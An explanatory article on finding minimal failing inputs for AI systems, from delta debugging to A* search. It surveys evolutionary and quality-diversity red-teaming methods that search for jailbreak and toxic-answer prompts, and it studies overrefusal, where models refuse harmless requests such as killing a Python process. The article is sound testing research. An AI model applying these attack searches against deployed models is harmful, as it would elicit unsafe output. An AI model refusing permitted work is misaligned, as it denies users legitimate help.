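# Minimal failing inputs for AI systems: how search finds them and when it can prove them minimal

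## What is a minimal failing input?

A minimal failing input is the smallest input that still makes a system fail a test. The idea comes from software debugging, where a programmer may want to find which line of a 900-line file crashes a program. For an AI system, the input may be a prompt (text sent to a language model), an episode (one complete run of a system in its environment) or the sequence of actions that leads an agent (an AI system that acts through tools) to a mistake. Testers use "minimal" in several senses, some of which are far harder to establish than others.

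Many failing inputs for AI systems come from red-teaming. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* describes this as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often in a controlled setting and together with its developers. Some people use the term for all AI testing, but *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that red-teaming is a single phase of testing and that the broader use misleads regulators. Neither account requires the failing inputs to be small, so minimizing them is a separate task.

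### Tests, fragments and costs

A *failing input* is one on which the system does what the tester counts as a failure. The *test function* runs the system on an input and returns a label. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, allow three labels: fail, pass, and unresolved (for inconclusive runs).

A short script can label whether a program crashed, but labelling a language model's answer often takes a second model acting as judge. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies overrefusal, the tendency of a model to refuse harmless requests. Its test function sends a candidate prompt to the model, passes the answer to a small judge model and returns "fail" if the judge classes the answer as a refusal. The paper reports strong agreement between the judge and human raters, but any errors the judge makes carry over to the minimal input. The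 model being tested may also answer the same prompt differently on a second try, so a single label can depend on chance.

The word "fail" can also label a result the tester wants to keep, and the mathematics is the same as when the tester is looking for the core of a bug. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) shrink few-shot prompts, which contain worked examples for the model to imitate, to find the part the model needs. Their test function returns the equivalent of "fail" when the shortened prompt still makes the model produce the same logical formulas as the full one, on two separate tasks and again on a repeat run. To avoid confusion, they rename the labels "preserved", "lost" and "unresolved". Across six models at two randomness settings, they removed an average of 65.3% of the characters in the examples, with individual runs ranging from 38.4% to 87.3%.

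The minimal failing input depends a good deal on how strict the test function is. A manuscript version of Zeller's 2002 paper, *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, describes feeding random characters to Unix utilities and shrinking the inputs that crashed them. For the utility FLEX, the shrunken input had 2,121 characters when any crash counted, but 6,749 when the crash also had to occur at the same place in the code, reached through the same chain of function calls. A looser test function lets the reducer switch from the original bug to a different one that needs less text. The overrefusal test is loose in the same way because it checks only whether the model refused, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a shortened prompt may trigger a refusal by a different mechanism from the original.

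A *fragment* is the unit that the search may add or remove, such as a character, a word, a sentence, a mouse click or one step of an agent. The *search space* is the set of all inputs the search may consider. Each input has a *cost*, which is a number such as its word count, the number of edits made to a given text or the number of steps in an episode.

Suppose a prompt has eight fragments, numbered 1 to 8, and a system fails exactly when its input contains fragments 3 and 4, or fragments 5, 6 and 7. The search may only delete fragments, and an input's size is the number of fragments left in it. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, from the empty prompt to the full one, and 88 of them fail. The two that matter are {3,4} and {5,6,7}, because every other failing input contains one of these plus extra fragments.

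### Four different claims

Suppose a tester starts from the full prompt, deletes fragments and ends with {5,6,7}. The tester might now make at least four claims about this result. The table lists them from weakest to strongest for a failing input with k fragments, assuming that the empty prompt passes.

| Claim | Meaning | Tests that confirm it | True of {5,6,7}? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | It has fewer fragments than the input the tester began with | None beyond the one that shows it fails | Yes |
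| 1-minimal | Removing any single fragment stops the failure | k (here 3) | Yes |
| Subset-minimal | No proper subset of it fails | 2ᵏ − 2 (here 6) | Yes |
| Minimum | No input in the search space with a lower cost fails | Every cheaper input in the search space | No, {3,4} is cheaper |

The last two rows are the easiest to confuse. Subset-minimality concerns only subsets of the input the tester already has, and {3,4} is not a subset of {5,6,7}, so further deletion cannot lead from one to the other. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, make the same distinction for explanations of a model's prediction, which are sets of input features that suffice to fix the prediction or to change it. They call the smallest such set "cardinally minimal". This is strictly stronger than subset-minimal, because every smallest set is subset-minimal but a subset-minimal set may not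 be the smallest. Zeller and Hildebrandt call a smallest failing input a "global minimum" and a subset-minimal one a "local minimum".

Zeller and Hildebrandt judged the global minimum practically impossible to compute, because relying on the test function alone means testing all 2ⁿ subsets of an input with n fragments. That is a little pessimistic when the minimum is small, since only subsets smaller than it need testing. In the eight-fragment prompt, eight tests of single fragments prove that {3,4} is a minimum. But the number of tests grows quickly. For a 100-word prompt with a failing core of six words, the proof requires testing about 79 million smaller subsets.

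The gap between 1-minimal and subset-minimal is easier to miss, and it does not appear in the eight-fragment prompt. It does appear when an agent that follows instructions literally is told "do not forget to delete the backups", and a tester counts any deletion of the backups as a failure. The instruction is cut into four fragments: "do not", "forget to", "delete" and "the backups". Given all four, the agent deletes the backups. Without "do not", the instruction becomes "forget to delete the backups", so the agent leaves them alone. Without "forget to", it becomes a prohibition. Without "delete", the agent has no action to take, and without "the backups", it has nothing to delete. Removing any one fragment stops the failure, so the instruction is 1-minimal. It is not subset-minimal, because "delete the backups", which keeps only two of the fragments, also fails. A tester who removed only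 one fragment at a time from the full instruction would not find this shorter failure.

Zeller and Hildebrandt define a scale between the two notions. An input is n-minimal if removing any n or fewer fragments stops the failure. The backup instruction is 1-minimal but not 2-minimal. They settle for 1-minimality because it is practical to compute, and acknowledge that it is an approximation.

### Monotone test functions

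The backup example goes wrong because adding text to a failing input can make it pass. A test function is *monotone* if this never happens, so that whenever S fails and S ⊆ T, T also fails. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) gives an equivalent definition, in which every subset of a passing set also passes.

Under a monotone test function, 1-minimal and subset-minimal coincide. To see why, let S be 1-minimal and suppose that some proper subset R of S also fails. R lacks at least one fragment i of S, so R is contained in S without i. By monotonicity, S without i also fails, which contradicts the 1-minimality of S. Checking that {5,6,7} is subset-minimal therefore takes three tests instead of six, and checking a set of thirty fragments takes thirty tests instead of roughly a billion. Bassan and colleagues use this fact to show that greedy one-at-a-time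 removal ends in a subset-minimal explanation whenever their scoring function is monotone, and that without monotonicity it sometimes does not.

Monotonicity also makes a passing test far more informative. In the eight-fragment prompt, {1,2,4,5,6,8} passes, so under a monotone test function all 64 of its subsets pass. {3,7} passes too, so these two tests show that no fragment fails on its own, which would otherwise take eight tests.

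A subset-minimal input may not be a minimum even when the test function is monotone. The eight-fragment test function is monotone, but its subset-minimal input {5,6,7} is one fragment longer than the smallest failing input.

Real systems readily violate monotonicity, so adding to a failing input can make the failure disappear. Zeller reduced a C program to 77 characters that still crashed the GNU compiler, then treated the compiler's options as further fragments. Adding either of two optimisation options stopped the crash. Language models can behave the same way, refusing a blunt question but answering it once the context is clear. Zhou and colleagues cite non-monotonic interactions among the parts of a prompt as a reason to read their results with care. They describe each shortened prompt as one sufficient trigger of the refusal, not as the unique root cause.

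### Minimal relative to what

All four claims depend on choices that the tester made before the search began. The most visible is how to divide the input into fragments. Zeller took a web page of 896 lines that crashed the Mozilla browser when printed. Deleting lines left only `<SELECT NAME="priority" MULTIPLE SIZE=7>`, which is 1-minimal because an empty page does not crash the browser. Deleting characters reduced that line to `<SELECT>`. Both results are correct for the fragments used. Zhou and colleagues delete whole sentences first and move to words only when a single sentence is left, to keep the candidates readable. They claim 1-minimality only for that choice of units and order of reduction.

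Minimality also depends on which changes the search may make. Deletion can only produce subsets of the original input. A search that may also replace words, reorder them or write new text has a much larger search space, which may contain a shorter failing input that shares nothing with the original prompt. Calling an input the shortest failing prompt is therefore a much stronger claim than calling it the shortest failing part of the original prompt.

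The minimum also depends on how size is measured. Suppose fragments 3 and 4 are sentences of twelve words each, while 5, 6 and 7 are single words. {3,4} is the minimum if we count fragments. Counted in words, the minimum is {5,6,7}, which has 3 words to the 24 in {3,4}. The choice of measure doesn't affect which sets are subset-minimal, because subset-minimality doesn't depend on size.

### What small failing inputs are for

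The oldest use of minimal failing inputs is diagnosis. In July 1999 the Mozilla project had more than 370 open bug reports that nobody had simplified, and recruited volunteers to cut them down by hand. Simplified reports are easier to read and reveal duplicates, because many reports that differ in irrelevant detail become the same once simplified. An input can also be a series of user actions instead of text. In one Mozilla case, the failing input was a recording of 95 actions, and three were enough to cause the crash: pressing Alt+P, pressing the mouse button on "Print", and releasing it.

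Cleve and Zeller argue that to prove a circumstance caused a failure, one has to remove it and see the failure disappear. Each fragment of a 1-minimal input meets this test when the others are kept in place, so 1-minimality is often enough for diagnosis.

Repairing a prompt can require finding more than one minimal failing input. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process running in the background. Their method isolates the word "kill", a second model replaces it with "terminate", and the first model no longer refuses. On two benchmarks of wrongly refused prompts, repairs of this kind cut refusals by 69.19% on average. In the eight-fragment prompt, however, a tester who finds {5,6,7} and rewrites fragment 6 still has a failing prompt, because fragments 3 and 4 are unchanged. Finding one subset-minimal input doesn't reveal how many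 others there are, and there can be many. If a system failed whenever any four of the eight fragments were present, there would be 70.

Small failing inputs also make good regression tests, which developers rerun after each change to see whether an old fault has returned. Zeller and Hildebrandt recommend simplifying every failing test automatically as part of the test run. Zhou and colleagues also generate new tests from the triggers they isolate. They extracted "create misleading" and "convincing hoaxes" from two refused prompts, then had a model write a harmless request about a magic show that contained both phrases. The model under test refused that request too. They built suites of roughly a thousand prompts per model this way.

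### Bounds on the least cost of failure

The remaining use is measuring robustness. If one system's smallest failing input is much larger than another's, the first system is more robust under that measure of size. This comparison requires the true minimum for each system, so a short or subset-minimal input is not enough. A tester who finds a 12-word failing prompt for one model and a 20-word one for another may only have searched the first model better.

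Until the minimum is known, a tester can report an upper and a lower bound on it. The *upper bound* is the size of the smallest failing input found so far. The *lower bound* is a size below which the tester has proved that no input fails. In the eight-fragment prompt, finding that {5,6,7} fails gives an upper bound of 3, and showing that every single fragment passes gives a lower bound of 2. The minimum is then 2 or 3. Finding that {3,4} also fails lowers the upper bound to 2, so the minimum is 2.

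Researchers have used such bounds for image classifiers for years. They usually measure a change to an image by its largest change to any one pixel, and they bound the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) gets its upper bound from an attack that looks for a damaging change, and its lower bounds from linear programs that certify a region as free of errors. On ten images of handwritten digits, for networks trained normally or against attacks, the certified lower bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the upper bound. Ten images is a small sample, and the gap could come from a weak attack or a loose proof.

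On small networks, an exact method can find the true minimum. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compared one such method, called a complete verifier, with incomplete verifiers, which return only a lower bound. In one comparison, the best certified lower bound was less than half the true minimum, and the gap grew as the networks got deeper.

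## Do the searches used in red-teaming find the shortest failing input?

Recent red-teaming programs find many failing prompts. Most of these programs ignore length, and even those that prefer short prompts don't prove that no shorter prompt fails, mainly because of the order in which they try candidates.

Almost any method that looks for failing inputs searches a graph. Each node is a candidate input, and each edge is a change that turns one candidate into another, such as adding a fragment, swapping a word or asking a language model for a rewrite. The eight-fragment prompt, which fails when it contains fragments 3 and 4 or fragments 5, 6 and 7, has a graph of 256 nodes, one for each subset of the fragments. An edge connects two subsets when adding one fragment to the first gives the second.

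A search starts from one or more nodes, often the empty prompt or a set of seed prompts. Expanding a node means generating the candidates one change away from it. New candidates wait in a queue to be expanded, and search methods differ mainly in which one they expand next. The answers below assume unlimited time, a finite number of possible changes to each candidate, and a cost of at least some fixed positive amount for each change.

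| Method | What it expands next | Does it find a failure if one exists? | Is the first failure found the cheapest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | The candidate fewest changes from the start | Yes | Yes, if every change costs the same |
| Uniform-cost | The candidate with the lowest cost so far | Yes | Yes, even if costs differ |
| Depth-first | The newest candidate | Only if the search space is finite | Not necessarily |
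| Greedy best-first | The candidate with the best score | Only if the search space is finite | Not necessarily |
| Beam | The best few candidates at each level, discarding the rest | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Evolutionary | High scorers in a changing population | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

### Searching in order of cost

Breadth-first search on the eight-fragment prompt tests subsets in order of size. The empty prompt and the eight single fragments pass. The search then tests the pairs in numerical order. The seven pairs containing fragment 1 and the six remaining pairs containing fragment 2 pass, and the next pair, {3,4}, fails on test 1 + 8 + 14 = 23. Because the search has already tested every smaller input and all of them passed, {3,4} is proven to be a shortest failing input, even if the test function isn't monotone.

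Testing the remaining pairs takes 14 more tests, or 37 in all, and shows that no other pair fails. After repairing {3,4}, a tester would need to run the same 37 tests to prove that no input of one or two fragments still fails. With 40 fragments, the total rises to 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 tests, and covering every subset of up to three fragments takes 10,701.

Breadth-first search orders candidates by number of changes, so it can miss the shortest failing input when fragments differ in length. Suppose again that fragments 3 and 4 are twelve-word sentences, fragments 5, 6 and 7 are single words, and the other three fragments have ten words each. Breadth-first search still returns {3,4}, which has 24 words. Uniform-cost search tests candidates in order of total words. It tests the empty prompt, then {5}, {6} and {7}, then the three pairs of these, and reaches {5,6,7} at test 8 with three words. The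 first failure it finds is guaranteed to be the shortest only if it waits to test each candidate until that candidate reaches the front of the queue, because it may generate a long candidate before a shorter one.

Not every search called "breadth-first" has the textbook guarantee of finding the shortest solution. *LLM-First Search* (2025), which compares ways for language models to explore possible solutions to a problem, includes a "breadth-first" baseline that expands only some of each node's successors, down to a fixed depth, so it can miss the shortest solution.

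### Searching by score

Depth-first search always extends the candidate it generated last. On the eight-fragment prompt it tests the empty prompt, {1}, {1,2}, {1,2,3} and {1,2,3,4}, and the last of these fails. This takes only five tests, but the failing prompt is twice the size of the minimum and isn't even 1-minimal, since it still fails without fragment 1. Depth-first search can do much worse on free text, where it can always add another word and may never return to the short candidates. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) gives a small example from problem solving with language models, in which depth-first search explores a whole branch before trying the one that holds the answer.

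Most red-teaming searches use a score, such as a judge model's rating of how close an answer comes to a failure. Greedy best-first search expands the candidate with the highest score. In the version that *LLM-First Search* uses as a baseline, a language model estimates the value of each state, and the search continues until it finds a solution or its budget runs out.

Suppose a judge rates {5} highest among the single fragments and {5,6} highest among the pairs. Greedy search spends one test on the empty prompt, eight on single fragments, and seven on the pairs that contain 5, then starts on the triples that contain 5 and 6. The fifth triple, {5,6,7}, fails at test 21. The search never tests {3,4}, because neither 3 nor 4 scores highest on its own. The judge's score measures how bad the answer looks, which may have little to do with how many more fragments are needed for a failure.

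The tester now has a lower bound of 2 and an upper bound of 3. One more test, on {6,7}, confirms that {5,6,7} is 1-minimal. Closing the gap between the bounds means testing the pairs that greedy search skipped. After the test on {6,7}, 20 of those pairs remain, including {3,4}.

Testers probably accept this because greedy search needs far fewer tests. With 40 fragments, it reaches a failing core of six in at most 226 tests if its score favors a correct fragment at each step. Testing every input of five fragments or fewer, to prove that none fails, takes 760,099 tests. A* search ranks each partial input by its length plus an estimate of how many more fragments it needs. It can avoid much of this work, but it is guaranteed to return the shortest failing input only if the estimate is never too high.

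Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best-scoring candidates at each size, called the beam width, and discards the rest. With a width of two and a judge that scores {5} and {6} highest, the search tests the 13 pairs that contain 5 or 6 and misses {3,4}. A width of seven would prevent this mistake whatever the scores, because the search would drop only one single-fragment candidate and could still reach {3,4} from 3 or 4. With a width of six, misleading scores can eliminate both 3 and 4.

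Even a narrow beam finds some failure in the eight-fragment prompt, because adding fragments eventually produces the full prompt, which fails. A search over free text has no such end point, so a beam may discard every candidate that would have led to a failure. Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training), can fail this way. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes it as a tree with a pruning rule that discards unpromising branches.

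Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates. It makes new ones by changing a parent (mutation) or combining several (crossover), scores them, and favours the high scorers as the next parents. If every prompt always had some chance of arising, then given unlimited time the search would almost surely find a failure if one existed. But a tester could never conclude from the search that no failure exists, or that no shorter one does.

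Distance in the graph also differs from prompt length, which the tester wants to minimize. An edge in an evolutionary search is usually a rewrite, and a rewrite can make a prompt longer. So even an exhaustive search in order of distance from the seeds would return the failing prompt that takes the fewest rewrites to reach, which need not be short.

### Toxicity, success and variety

*ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) evolves questions that draw toxic answers out of a language model. Each run starts from 100 harmful questions and lasts 50 generations. In every generation, the program picks two or three questions as parents, and a language model rewrites each parent in ten ways and combines pairs of parents in two more. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, answers each new question once, and Google's Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, scores the answer from 0 to 1. The next parents are a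 mix of questions that score within 30% of the best so far and weaker ones.

This score does not include length. One of Shelar and Desell's example rewrites turns a 15-word question into a 45-word one. Their most reliable operators were small edits, such as swapping a word for a synonym or an antonym, which leave the length nearly unchanged. None of the twelve operators is designed to delete words, although the one that changes a question's style may select "concise".

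Ten runs produced 437 distinct elite questions, with toxicity scores between 0.28 and 0.60 and a mean of 0.342. To look for a minimal failing input, a tester would first have to choose a score that counts as failure. At least three-quarters of the questions scored below 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 would leave few failures to minimize. Some of the high scores may also be luck, because the target answered each question only once during the search. The same questions averaged between 0.158 and 0.240 on six other models.

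*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) describes the successor to ToxSearch, which groups similar prompts into "species" and chooses parents by species. This should stop the search from crowding around one topic. The score still comes from a moderation classifier, now with a 15% deduction when the model refuses. Neither the score nor the grouping favors shorter prompts. Across ten runs of 2,000 evaluations per configuration, there was no reliable difference in final scores between two ways of forming species, and more species didn't necessarily mean more varied top prompts.

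Quality-diversity search mainly aims to find good examples of many different kinds. It stores them in an archive, a grid with one cell for each combination of, say, a type of harm and a style of attack. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) draws a stored prompt at random, picks a cell to aim for and has a language model write a batch of variants for that cell. It drops near-duplicates and sends the rest to the target model. A judge model then estimates the probability that each answer is unsafe, and every prompt whose answer scores above 0.6 joins the cell.

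On HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 malicious requests, RainbowPlus got unsafe answers to an average of 81.1% of requests across twelve models, compared with 77.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, its strongest rival. RainbowPlus's rate ranged from 98.0% on Starling 7B to 6.0% on GPT-4.1 Nano. In a separate comparison, RainbowPlus collected an average of 10,418 prompts against Ministral 8B, while its predecessor Rainbow Teaming, which stores one prompt per cell, kept 100.

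If a short prompt and a long one both pass the threshold, both go into the cell and neither has an advantage. A tester could still sort the archive by length and report the length of the shortest failing prompt as an upper bound on the minimum. With thousands of prompts to choose from, that bound might be close to the minimum, but the method gives no lower bound to compare it with.

*T-MAP* (2026) applies the same kind of archive to agents, with eight types of risk and eight styles of attack. The test function grades a trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's actions and observations. From lowest to highest, the four grades mean that the agent refused, that its tool calls produced errors, that it achieved part of the harm, and that it achieved all of it. In each round, one language model diagnoses why earlier prompts succeeded or failed, another writes a new prompt, the agent runs it, and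 a judge model grades the trace. The judge's grades had a rank correlation of 0.83 with those of human annotators.

The experiments allowed 300 prompts in each of five environments, which included email, a web browser and a file system. On average, 57.8% of the 64 cells ended with a prompt that caused the full harm, compared with 32.5% for an evolutionary search that didn't analyse the traces. Part of the gain comes from a record of which tool calls have followed one another successfully. Removing only this record lowered the share of fully successful attacks from 58.40% to 45.71%.

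That record is a graph, with tools as nodes and transitions between them as edges, so one could perhaps search it for the shortest harmful sequence of calls. *T-MAP* uses it only to guide the model that writes the prompts. When two prompts reach the same grade, the judge picks the one whose trace gets further with the critical steps of the attack. This rule may well favour longer traces.

A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. *EvoFlint* (2026), another quality-diversity system, argues that red-teaming should produce maps of a model's weaknesses instead of lists of attacks. It extends the archive to conversations of several turns and reports a mean success rate of 72.1% across four models. Against one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, it had no success in the chemical and biological category. That empty region of the map doesn't show that the model is safe there, because the result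 holds only for the search's budget and evolutionary search can miss failures that exist. For the same reason, it gives no lower bound on the length of a failing conversation.

### Small changes and likely prompts

Two other red-teaming methods have objectives much closer to minimality. Nöther, Singla and Radanović (2025), in *Text-Diffusion Red-Teaming of Large Language Models*, look for harmful prompts near a given reference prompt. Their method, DART, tries to solve the problem

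maximize harm(P′) subject to distance(P, P′) ≤ ε,

where P is the reference prompt, P′ the modified one and ε a budget for the change. A tester who wanted the smallest change that causes a failure would turn the problem round and minimize the distance subject to P′ failing. The two problems are closely connected. If a tester could solve DART's problem exactly and found no failing prompt at ε = 0.5, the smallest damaging change would have to be larger than 0.5.

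DART doesn't solve the problem exactly. It converts the reference prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a trained model shifts those numbers in a single step. A separate program then turns the result back into text. The training penalizes shifts that exceed the budget but doesn't rule them out. The distance measures difference in meaning, so a prompt could gain many words and stay close to the reference.

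In tests on three target models, DART generally succeeded more often than the five other approaches at roughly the same similarity to the reference prompt. On the most robust target, Llama 2 7B, every method found few harmful prompts close to the reference. Nöther and colleagues point out that some reference prompts probably have no harmful version nearby, so nobody knows what success rate a perfect search would reach. The same uncertainty applies to all the success rates above.

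ASTPrompter looks for failing prompts that are likely to occur. The idea comes from adaptive stress testing, a technique for finding probable failures of systems such as self-driving cars. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, train one language model to continue an ordinary conversation in a way that makes a second model produce unsafe text. The reward adds up how unsafe the second model's reply is, how unsafe the reply and the prompt are together, and a term for the prompt's likelihood:

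γ · log p(a | s) / len(a).

Here a is the attacking text, s is the conversation so far, p is the probability the second model assigns to the text, and γ is a weight.

ASTPrompter's likelihood term does not inherently favour short prompts, because it divides the logarithm of a prompt's probability by the prompt's length. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the words or word pieces that a model processes), so without this division each extra token could only make a prompt less likely. For example, a two-token prompt whose tokens each have probability 1/4 has a total probability of 1/16, while a ten-token prompt whose tokens each have probability 1/2 has a total probability of 1/1,024. The likelihood term favours the ten-token prompt because its average token is more likely.

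Without the division, each token would add a cost of −log p, and uniform-cost search could in principle find the most probable failing prompt. But that prompt might not be the shortest, since a few rare words can be less probable than a long run of common ones.

Hardy and colleagues do generate likely prompts. Against Llama 3.1 8B, 39.0% of the replies were classified as unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the best alternative method, and the prompts were only slightly less predictable than ordinary text from the model. These figures come from a single training run against a target without safety tuning, and they rely on labels from one classifier.

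### Programs that prefer short prompts

Some red-teaming programs do take length into account. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) multiplies the attacker's reward for success by a length term, along with other terms. Without the length term, the attacking model could make its prompts look varied by padding them with arbitrary text. The paper also favors short, simple attacks because ordinary users are more likely to stumble on them. However, the penalty is constant below a minimum length, so the attacker gains nothing by shortening a prompt beyond that point.

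*Be a Multitude to Itself* (2025) describes four operations for varying a successful prompt, one of which is shortening the text. Alotaibi and Ahmed's program, REPRO, is designed with prompt length as one of four objectives, along with attack success, transfer to other settings and resistance to detection. It is meant to keep the prompts that no other prompt beats on all four at once. But the published experiments use only attack success as an objective and report no prompt lengths.

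REPRO also stops as soon as its judge accepts a prompt, after a median of 24 queries to the target. Breadth-first search can safely stop at the first failure because every smaller candidate has already passed. REPRO doesn't try candidates in order of size, so the prompt it stops at could be many times longer than the minimum.

A stronger length term would probably give shorter prompts, but it wouldn't prove that they are the shortest. To prove that, a search has to rule out every shorter candidate, whereas evolutionary programs stop after a set number of generations or prompts. Ruling them all out is feasible for small problems. The 2,000 evaluations that Shelar and Desell allow each run would cover every subset of up to two fragments of a 62-fragment prompt, or up to three fragments of a 22-fragment one. A red-teamer who already has a failing prompt of that size could use another 2,000 evaluations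 to learn whether any two or three of its fragments are enough to cause the failure.

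## When does A* search guarantee the cheapest failing input?

A* search can prove that a failing input is the cheapest if its heuristic, which estimates the remaining cost, is never too high. It can do this with fewer tests than uniform-cost search.

*A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) introduced A* with the example of road travel. No road between two cities is shorter than the straight line between them. A search for the shortest route can therefore ignore any city from which even a straight line to the destination would make the trip longer than another route.

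### How the search works

For each node n, A* computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is the heuristic's estimate of the cost of getting from n to a failing input. The sum estimates the total cost of the cheapest failing input that the search can reach through n. The search then runs as follows.

1. Put the start node on the queue with g = 0.
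2. Take the node with the lowest f off the queue, breaking ties in any way.
3. Run the test function on that node. If it fails, stop and return it.
4. If it passes, expand it, and put each successor on the queue with its g and f. If the search has already reached a successor by a dearer path, keep the cheaper path. If it has already expanded that successor, put it back on the queue.
5. Go back to step 2. If the queue is empty, no input in the search space fails.

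When h is zero everywhere, f equals g and A* becomes uniform-cost search.

### Why the first failure is the cheapest

Let h\*(n) be the cost of the cheapest way from n to a failing input, and let C\* be the cost of the cheapest failing input. A heuristic is *admissible* if 0 ≤ h(n) ≤ h\*(n) for every node n.

Suppose the heuristic is admissible, but A* takes a failing input t off the queue at a cost above C\*. Follow a cheapest path from the start to a failing input, and stop at the first node n that A* has not yet expanded at its lowest possible cost. A* has already expanded the node before n at its lowest cost, so n is on the queue, and g(n) is as low as it can be. (If n is the start node, it is on the queue with g = 0.) Then

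f(n) = g(n) + h(n) ≤ g(n) + h\*(n) = C\* < g(t) ≤ f(t).

So n had a lower f than t, and A* would have taken n off the queue first. This contradicts the assumption, so the first failing input that A* takes off the queue has cost C\*.

A* doesn't need to test the nodes that remain on the queue, because each has an f of at least C\*, and f is never more than the cost of the cheapest failing input reachable by extending the path the search has found to that node.

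A heuristic h is *consistent* if h is zero at every failing input and h(m) ≤ c(m,n) + h(n) for every edge from m to n, where c(m,n) is the cost of the edge. The inequality means that the estimate never falls by more than the cost of the step. Adding up these inequalities along a path to a failing input shows that every consistent heuristic is admissible. Some admissible heuristics are not consistent, which matters in step 4.

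Suppose a graph has the edges S→A (cost 1), A→C (cost 1), S→C (cost 3) and C→G (cost 3), and only G fails. The cheapest path is S-A-C-G, which costs 5. Let h(A) = 4, the true remaining cost, and let h be zero elsewhere. This heuristic is admissible, but it isn't consistent because h falls by 4 on the edge from A to C, which costs only 1. A* first expands C through the direct edge from S, since f(C) = 3 and f(A) = 5. It then expands A and finds a cheaper way to C. It returns the path that costs 5 if it puts C back on the queue, and otherwise returns S-C-G, which costs 6.

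With a consistent heuristic, A* has already found the lowest-cost path to a node when it first expands it, so it never has to expand that node again. Repeat expansions are also unnecessary when a search only adds fragments to a prompt and each fragment has a fixed cost, because adding the same fragments in any order gives the same total cost.

Consistency also affects efficiency. Hart and colleagues argued that, apart from ties, no other method with the same information and the same guarantee expands fewer nodes than A*. *Generalized Best-First Search Strategies and the Optimality of A\** (Dechter and Pearl, 1985) showed that this is true for consistent heuristics. For heuristics that are only admissible, A* can expand nodes that another algorithm safely skips, and no single algorithm is best.

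### The other conditions

The guarantee also requires every edge to have a non-negative cost. If a tester measures cost by prompt length and lets the search delete words, each deletion has a negative cost. Suppose adding one word to a ten-word prompt gives an 11-word prompt that fails. Adding two words instead gives a 12-word prompt that passes, but deleting eight words from that prompt leaves a four-word prompt that fails. With h = 0, the search takes the 11-word prompt off the queue first and stops before it reaches the four-word one. Zero is an overestimate because the true remaining cost from the 12-word prompt is −8.

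Hart and colleagues go further and assume that every edge costs at least some fixed positive amount. Without this assumption, a search could follow an endless chain of changes that cost 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The total never reaches 1, so the search might never get to a failing input that costs 2.

The costs don't have to be sums, though. Holte and Zilles, in *On the Optimal Efficiency of Cost-Algebraic A\**, cite a 2005 proof by Edelkamp and colleagues that an admissible heuristic is enough for A* to guarantee the cheapest result under a wider class of cost measures, called cost algebras.

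As in uniform-cost search, the tester should normally test each node only when it reaches the front of the queue. It can test nodes earlier if it treats the cost of the first failure as an upper bound and continues until no node on the queue has a lower f.

Finally, A* has to run until it takes a failing input off the queue. If the budget runs out first, the lowest f on the queue is still a lower bound on the cost of the cheapest failing input, because the proof shows that the queue always holds a node whose f is at most C\*. For example, if the lowest f is 7 when the search stops, no input that costs less than 7 fails. Beam search loses this bound because it may discard the node the proof relies on.

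Running tests in parallel saves time when each test is a slow call to a model, but it also disturbs the search order. *Best-First Heuristic Search for Multicore Machines* (2014) describes parallel variants of these searches. They don't follow a strict order, so they can't stop at the first solution and must explore or rule out all the remaining nodes.

### A search that succeeds

Suppose a system fails once some score has risen by 5 points. Five words are available, which add 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 points. Each word costs 1, can be used once, and adds the same number of points whatever the other words are. For a given set of words, the deficit is the number of points still missing, and the heuristic is

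h = deficit ÷ largest weight among the unused words, rounded up.

This heuristic is admissible because no unused word can reduce the deficit by more than the largest weight. It is also consistent, because adding a word lowers h by at most the step cost of one. The table shows the values after A* has expanded the empty set.

| Words used so far | Deficit | Largest unused weight | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
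| None | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The 3-point word | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Either 2-point word | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Either 1-point word | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Three single words tie at f = 2. Expanding any of them adds a failing pair to the queue, the 3-point word plus a 2-point word, which also has f = 2. If A* takes that pair next, it expands only two nodes in total. With the worst tie-breaking, it expands all three single words first, for a total of four. The pairs that pass all have f = 3, so they can't delay it further.

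Uniform-cost search expands the empty set and all five single words before it tests any pair, so it expands at least six nodes. In the worst case it also expands the eight passing pairs, for a total of 14 nodes. A* never tests either 1-point word, because f = 3 means that any failing set containing one has at least three words.

The search can examine fewer inputs because the weights are known to add up and their values are known. If two words can reinforce each other, the deficit may close faster than the heuristic predicts. Verification tools usually get admissible heuristics by simplifying a model of the system, but it is harder to say whether something similar is possible for language models.

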